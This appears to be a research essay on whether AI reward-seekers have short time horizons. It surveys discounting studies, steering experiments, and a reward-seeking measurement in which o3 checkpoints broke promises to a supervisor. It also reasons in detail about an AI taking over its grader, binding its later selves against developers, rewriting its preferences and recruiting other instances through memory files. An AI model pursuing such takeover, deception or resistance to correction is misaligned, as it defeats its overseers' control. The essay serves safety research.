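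GPT-4o had a smooth discount curve in one study and scattered answers in another. The studies differed in stakes and format, but averaging may also explain part of the discrepancy. Mazeika and colleagues generally pool repeated answers with the options in both orders, and a smooth average can hide erratic individual choices. Individual choices also matter for safety, because a single decision to tamper with a grader may be enough to do harm.

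Prompts could set time preference in the two models that followed instructions best, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which are both reasoning models. When Mazyaki and colleagues told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only these two changed their choices almost as much as the scale allowed. They also became less patient when asked to imagine living through a national disaster, and more patient when asked to play a finance minister.

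### Frontier models and deadlines

The broadest test in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study covered 30 models, with 960 prompts each. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon at which the outcome would count. When that horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so a sensible agent should choose it however patient it is.

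Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model the researchers studied most closely, chose the payment that could not arrive in time in 47–53% of these cases. This near-even split arose because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first, not because it weighed the options and found them equal. When the order was swapped, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. Several leading models did far better. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 100% or very close to it, and a few others, including o3, scored at least 95%.

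Mazeika and colleagues interpret such order effects more charitably, arguing that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" may always pick the same letter to express indifference. That could explain inconsistent answers about two similar sums of money, but not these answers, because indifference makes no sense when one payment would come years too late.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models got their high scores by following a simple rule of taking the early payment whenever the horizon was under ten years. The models' choices do switch abruptly at ten years, but a model that reasoned perfectly would switch there too, because the later payment arrives after exactly ten years. A better reason for suspicion is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time.

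When the prompt gave no horizon, the leading models mostly chose to wait. Claude Opus 4.7 took the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 took it 88%. Both always waited for $300,000 or more, but GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 only 62.5% of the time. Under hyperbolic discounting, preferring $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months requires a discount rate k below about 0.0015 a day, so GPT-5.4's k may have been near that value. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have had no consistent time preference. It waited 100% of the time when the early payment came first in the prompt and 23% of the time when it came second.

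These results are evidence against assuming that capable models are impatient about everything. However, they come from single questions, and none of the studies followed an agent through a long task to see whether it would give up something now for a benefit much later.

### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A simple classifier that read the activations at layer 26 separated short-term from long-term examples with 99.2% accuracy. The activations also represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. This ordering changed to a two-way split between "short" and "long" at the point where the user's turn ended and the model's began.

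The researchers then changed the model's activations while it was running by adding a direction associated with long-term answers, a technique called steering. This worked best in layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, the strongest steering they report without a loss of quality multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction made its open-ended answers focus on immediate problems. Stronger steering made the text worse.

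Developers who used steering to give a model a short horizon would create a tendency rather than a limit, because odds of 3.4 to 1 would raise an even chance to only 77%. Steering also changed the model's answers about other people's plans, and the same direction might not affect how much the model wants its own reward.

### What choices about money leave out

Many of these questions ask for advice or put the model in someone else's position. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), for example, a user can take one sum now or another later and asks, "What should I choose?" The researchers varied the ratio between the sums, the delay and the overall scale, which gave 768 answers for each steering condition. This test can show whether steering would change financial advice, but a model could recommend patience to every user and still care only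 about its score on the current answer.

People can also borrow and save money at interest. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns about 18% a year, far more than a savings account pays. An adviser who knew this would recommend waiting even to an impatient client who could borrow, since the client could spend some of the money early and still come out ahead. An AI can't borrow against next year's reward, so its attitude to delay would matter much more.

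Time preferences are also harder to measure in a reward-seeker, because it would answer questions about money in whatever way it expected its grader to approve of, and graders probably like prudent advice. An AI that cared only about the next five minutes would therefore have as much reason to sound far-sighted as one that cared about the next century.

Mazyaki and colleagues came closer to asking about models' own preferences by telling them to act as an AI agent or assistant. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini then made future-oriented choices, and the researchers concluded that the models see themselves as future-oriented. But the prompt still assigned them a role, as with the finance minister, and the payments were still a few cents. These models may simply have learned that people expect an AI to be patient.

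### How strongly models follow their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests the first premise of the short-horizon argument, that the AI wants reward. A model trying to do what its developers intend and a model trying to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

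Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may treat them as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models could not just copy the behaviour.

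A model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

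grader gap = rate of comprehensions when only the grader wants them − rate when only users want them

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that always followed the grader's preference would have a gap of 100 percentage points. To average across tests, the researchers used log-odds, which stay sensitive to changes when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

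The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap in its favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Pairings without the grader changed little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

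A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
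|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. But believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to falsify records to succeed. Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps as a side effect of making honesty more prominent in general.

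Training a model to cheat increased the gap as well. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Kimi K2.5 to exploit flaws in their tests. On the comprehension question, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that this difference matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

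These results make the first premise more plausible for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. They don't establish it for the models people use, since the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. They also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, as the premise requires, or as a means to something else.

The experiment gives no evidence for or against the second premise. The documents described what the grader rewards, but the experiment did not vary when the reward arrives. A model that cared only about the current task and a model that wanted high scores for the next thousand years would both have switched to comprehensions.

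### A test of how a model discounts its own reward

Researchers could adapt the same method to measure time preference. They would need a model with a large grader gap, such as the late o3 checkpoint, because a model that doesn't care about its grader has no preference about when the reward comes.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on invented documents in which a grader gives 1 point for single quotation marks as soon as a task ends, and an audit 200 days later adds 2 points to the same task's score for double quotation marks. A second copy would learn the same scheme with the quotation marks swapped, to cancel out any preference for one style. If the copies chose the early and late points equally often, a 200-day delay would halve the value of reward to the model. Under hyperbolic discounting, that corresponds to a discount rate k of 0.005 per day.

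An audit after ten years would then show whether the discount curve is hyperbolic or exponential. If both kinds of discounter halved the value of reward over 200 days, the hyperbolic one would choose 20 points after ten years over 1 immediate point, while the exponential one would require more than 300,000.

The money questions do not distinguish an on-episode reward-seeker from an AI with calendar-time myopia. To test for the difference, the researchers could run another version in which the late points go to other copies of the model. An on-episode reward-seeker would ignore those points however soon they came, while an AI with calendar-time myopia might ignore only the ones that came too late.

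The model might prefer early points only because it doubts that the audit will ever happen. To test this, some of the documents could describe an audit that nobody can cancel or alter. If the preference then disappeared, the model was discounting only for the risk of interruption, which control of the reward channel could remove. If the preference remained, it would be better evidence for the kind of discounting that the short-horizon argument depends on.

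Testing five delays, five sizes of late reward and both pairings of style with timing would require 50 trained copies, compared with 144 in the o3 experiment. It would be harder to get the model to believe the documents and remember them while it worked. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the invented facts on some tasks, and a model that forgot about the audit would look impatient. Choosing a style of quotation marks also takes no effort and carries no risk, so a model that waited for late points in this test might still be unwilling to risk a takeover for them.

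## Whether a short horizon would last

The fifth premise of the short-horizon argument is that the AI's horizon stays short as the AI thinks, acts and goes through further training. But the AI might lengthen its own horizon on purpose, or its goals might drift without any decision to change them.

### Why an impatient AI might stay impatient

An AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose the coding AI has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day and could raise it to 0.999. With the higher factor, it would spend a week taking over the grader and earn no reward during that week. At its current factor, that plan is worth 4.8 days of full reward, while ordinary work is worth 8. The AI would therefore reject the change, and would give up as much as 3.2 days of full reward to stop its developers from imposing it.

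The passage of time does not change this AI's preferences either. On Monday, it values Thursday's reward at 0.9 times Wednesday's, and on Wednesday it still does. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called this the "harmony case". He showed that, among people who discount by distance from the present, only those who discount at a constant rate will always stick to their earlier plans.

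Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent at time k gives to reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent, meaning that it never departs from an earlier plan merely because time has passed, exactly when

dₜᵏ = αₖ × dₜ¹ for every t from k onwards

where αₖ is a single number for each k. The later self can scale all the weights up or down together, but it has to keep their ratios.

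An on-episode reward-seeker meets this condition until its episode ends, and it has no reason to interfere with what it will want in the next episode. An AI with hyperbolic discounting fails the condition. So does an AI with calendar-time myopia, because its window moves forward to include days it used to ignore.

Time consistency does not guarantee that a short horizon stays short. An agent that weights each reward by a power of its age when it receives the reward is time-consistent, yet its horizon grows as it gets older. Its earlier plans already account for this growth, so it has no reason to prevent it.

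### Planning a takeover and putting it off

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example of a preference reversal. An agent gives reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have a choice between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

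A takeover can produce the same reversal. Suppose the coding AI has these weights and its control of the grader would last for a year whenever it began. If the AI started the takeover today, it would lose 2.07 in discounted reward and gain only 0.78. If it started in 30 days, it would lose 0.17 and gain 0.47, so it favors that plan. But after 30 days, the losses are immediate again and the AI would rather put the takeover off. An exponential discounter would not reverse its preference this way, because a 30-day delay shrinks its losses and gains by the same factor.

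An AI that does not foresee its own preference reversals could postpone the takeover forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the next two steps and can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more, so it never collects anything. They add that this seems to rarely cause serious trouble for game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, presumably because few games have such rewards.

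Researchers disagree about whether a capable AI would have time-inconsistent preferences. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. Miller and Yampolskiy think it is compatible with rationality as economists define it, because a person can disagree with their later self, as they might with someone else, and still make the best choice by their own preferences each time. Both views can be right. An agent can predict its reversals correctly and still have them, so the more interesting question is what it does about the reversals it predicts.

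### Binding later selves

Strotz describes two strategies for someone who foresees a change of mind. The first is to choose the best plan that their later selves will follow. For the coding AI, starting today is worse than never starting, and the same will be true tomorrow, so an AI that plans this way and can't commit itself will never start. Lattimore and Hutter treat the later selves as players in a game, one for each step, and prove that there is always an overall plan that no single player has a reason to abandon.

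The second strategy is to take the choice away from the later self. Strotz's epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Ordinary people do the same with savings plans that pay poor interest but are hard to get out of.

The coding AI could write a program today that will take over the grader in a month and that it can't later stop. The program would have to remain unstoppable for most of the takeover too, because the AI would rather give up and go back to work on each of the first six days, and would finish willingly only on the seventh. So an AI that would have procrastinated forever becomes dangerous if it can bind itself. However, the arrangement is worth only about 0.31 of a day's reward to the AI, so it would not write the program if doing so meant losing more than about seven hours of full reward or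 carried a comparable risk.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI could also rewrite its own preferences. It would replace the weight 1/(1+t) with

1/(1+t+m)

where m is the number of days since the change. This fixes the ratios between dates as the AI saw them on the day it made the change. At first nothing is different. A month later, the modified AI gives tomorrow's reward 31/32 of the weight of today's, while an unmodified one would give it half. The AI has made its later self far more patient, and by its own standards at the time it was right to. The claim that an impatient AI has no reason to become patient is therefore true of exponential discounters and false of hyperbolic ones.

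Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why an AI might not make this change, at least at first. Its developers may have prevented it from altering its preferences, or it may dislike altering them. It may want to hide its ability to do so until people no longer control it. If it is racing to acquire resources, it may not want to spare the time. They also consider an AI that expects to travel near a black hole, where it could no longer rely on a single measure of elapsed time. Finally, an AI may have other ways to control its later self, such as leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that it makes sense for the later self to follow the earlier plan. This is risky because a weakened self may also handle surprises badly.

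Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often mainly because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. That uncertainty also leads them to give things up to keep their options open. An AI that had committed itself to one plan for capturing its grader would be stuck with that plan even if the developers replaced the grader the following week.

Whether an AI needs lasting control to bind its later selves depends on its plan. The commitment has to last as long as anyone could usefully undo it, including developers who might delete the program or retrain the AI. For the takeover in a month's time, this is about 36 days. A hyperbolic discounter that wanted to protect its reward for decades would need a commitment lasting nearly as long, which would give it an extra reason to keep people away from its model weights and reward channel. An exponential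 discounter doesn't have this extra reason, and a nearly exponential one has little. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change only slightly from one time to the next, it loses little by letting its later selves decide.

### Discounting from a fixed date

Strotz also distinguished between discounting an event by how far away it is and discounting it by its calendar date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September more as the day gets closer, or he might value it because that day is his birthday. Only discounting by how far away an event is can make him change his plans as time passes. That might seem like a reason to build an AI that discounts from a fixed date, such as the day it was switched on.

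Stuart Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* points out that such an AI would eventually behave strangely. Suppose it discounts by 10% a year. After about 70 years, a reward has only about 0.1% of the weight it would have had at the start. If the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, its best option from then on is to look for a way to travel back. This behaviour is time-consistent, because the AI's earlier self would have agreed with it.

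Commenters objected that searching makes sense only if it raises the chance of success, and that 0.1% is far too high. Armstrong replied that an exponential discount factor will eventually fall below most small probabilities. At 10% a year, it falls below even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in about 2,200 years.

A reward-seeker could run into the same problem much sooner, without time travel, if people can still revise its old scores. Suppose the coding AI has a γ of 0.9 per day, counted from its first day. After 60 days, getting full reward every day forever is worth 0.018 to it. Raising its first day's score from 0.8 to 1 is worth 0.2, about eleven times as much, so the AI would give up all its future reward to change that one score.

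Armstrong's repair is to keep moving the starting date. At regular intervals, or even continuously, the developers would replace the AI's high weights on the past with zero or a small value, and compensate it in utility for any loss so it had no reason to resist. He admits that the repair is imperfect, because before an adjustment the AI could build other agents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present. Capping the utility it could get at any one time would make this less worthwhile. Armstrong would prefer not to use discounting at all, but thinks some agent designs may need it. The repair also assumes that developers can edit an AI's preferences directly, which they can't do with this precision in a language model.

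### Small long-term goals

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI has one goal and one way of discounting. Redwood Research expects real reward-seekers to have mixed motives, perhaps including a slight concern for the distant future that training neither deliberately created nor removed. Even a slight concern can matter a great deal because the future it applies to is so large.

Suppose the coding AI gives 99% of its concern to reward discounted at γ = 0.9 per day and 1% to reward discounted at γ = 0.9999. Permanent full reward is worth

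0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 110

and the 1% provides 91% of the total. The week-long takeover is worth about 105 to this AI and ordinary work about 88, so it would start immediately. A long-term share of just 0.16% would be enough to tip the balance. This assumes that the AI simply adds the two concerns together. If it gave each a fixed share of influence, however much was at stake, the takeover would score 0.48 against 0.8 for work, and the AI would carry on coding.

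Redwood Research thinks a small long-term goal might also gain influence as the AI reflects on what it wants. A long-term goal gives the AI a strong reason to shape its later values, while a goal such as getting the most reward now gives it little. Over many rounds of reflection, goals the AI acts to preserve should tend to outlast the others. Satisfying the AI's short-term wants might speed this up, a risk Redwood raises for AIs that want influence in deployment.

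Redwood itself notes a weakness in the argument. Changing an AI's values has immediate effects as well as distant ones, so the AI may also have short-term reasons to care how they change. It may also have scruples about letting its values move away from what its developers intended. And a pure on-episode reward-seeker has no long-term concern for reflection to amplify.

### What reward means in deployment

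"Get a high reward" is a clear aim during training, but in deployment there may be no reward. An AI that has been running a company's servers for months, and knows that its developers don't train on this work, has strong evidence that nobody will score it. Redwood Research thinks its behaviour is then hard to predict, perhaps even for the AI. If the AI is also powerful enough to greatly affect the world, it has good reason to think carefully about what it wants, and it could reach almost any answer. Concepts like reward may also be hard to apply to the options a very capable AI considers. For example, it isn't obvious what a reward-seeker should do with complete control of its own reward process, or with resources in space.

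The AI might always act as if it were in training, however unlikely that seemed, and try to imagine how someone could be scoring it. This would keep its horizon short. Training favours this habit to some extent, because an AI that wrongly concludes it is in deployment may slack off and lose reward. But the pressure is weak if real deployment makes the AI more confident that it has left training than anything in training did. An AI without the habit would act more on its other motives, which might be better or worse than reward-seeking.

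Developers could also remove the ambiguity by continuing to train the AI on its deployment work. Scoring each task separately would again favour a short horizon, but only where pursuing a distant goal lowers the AI's reward. If the AI can leave a note for later instances without lowering its reward, training would not discourage this.

### How a long-term goal could spread

A long-term goal might need to arise in only one AI instance to spread to others. Redwood Research describes a case in which one instance among many starts pursuing an ambitious aim, whether by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it covered up a failure and then had to hide the cover-up. Helpers are useful for almost any ambitious aim, so the instance has a reason to recruit others through memory files, chat channels, shared code or training updates. An instance motivated only by its own score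 has no such reason. Redwood considers the recruitment scenario the most plausible way for AIs inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it still thinks this is unlikely at present. As an example of a trait spreading between instances, it cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this route with an agent that can't achieve a misaligned goal in its current situation, so it writes the goal into memory for a later instance that doesn't already have that goal. The first agent already cares about what happens after its session, which a short horizon is supposed to prevent, so the test doesn't cover agents with short horizons.

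Short-horizon instances might also resist recruitment. An on-episode reward-seeker that finds a note meant to recruit it will follow the note only if it expects to gain reward within its own episode, or if reading the note changes what it wants. If an AI keeps no memory between tasks, each instance starts from the original weights, and any drift in the previous instance's goals is lost.

### Experiments on goal drift

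Experiments on "goal drift" test whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising emissions, and stakeholders then sent messages pressing for a competing one, such as profit. In other runs, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions.

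All four models drifted from their goals to some extent. With forceful instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. To find out why, the researchers filled the same length of text with one repeated token, which caused little drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless ones, drift increased with the number replaced. They concluded that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive.

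In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test on models from 2025. Every model stayed on its goal for 30 steps under pressure except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, with 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned. Many of the others correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited.

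The second study makes one part of Redwood's story more believable, because a model can pick up another agent's departure from instructions just by continuing that agent's work. But neither study provides much evidence about time horizons. The goals came from prompts, and Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training. The agents also drifted towards whatever behaviour filled their context, which was no more long-term than what they had been told to do. If copying is the main cause of this drift, a long record of caring only about the current task might even help keep a model's horizon short.

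*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed an agent built on Qwen3-32B that saved its experience from harmless web tasks and reused it over more than 800 steps. The agent's rate of unsafe behaviour on a separate test rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to the starting level. This is a small change in one agent, and the test did not measure the agent's goals or time horizon. To detect a lengthening horizon, researchers would have to measure how an agent values later reward both before and after a long deployment.

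Redwood Research suggests that developers audit their AIs throughout deployment, since tests done beforehand can reveal only the goals an AI starts with. Developers could also limit the channels through which instances leave each other messages that people can't read. To test these measures, Redwood proposes changing the usual safety exercise, in which a team of people plays a hostile AI and controls everything it does. Instead, the team would control only a small, perhaps random, share of the AI's actions, and would have to cause a failure elsewhere by spreading its goal to instances that began without it.
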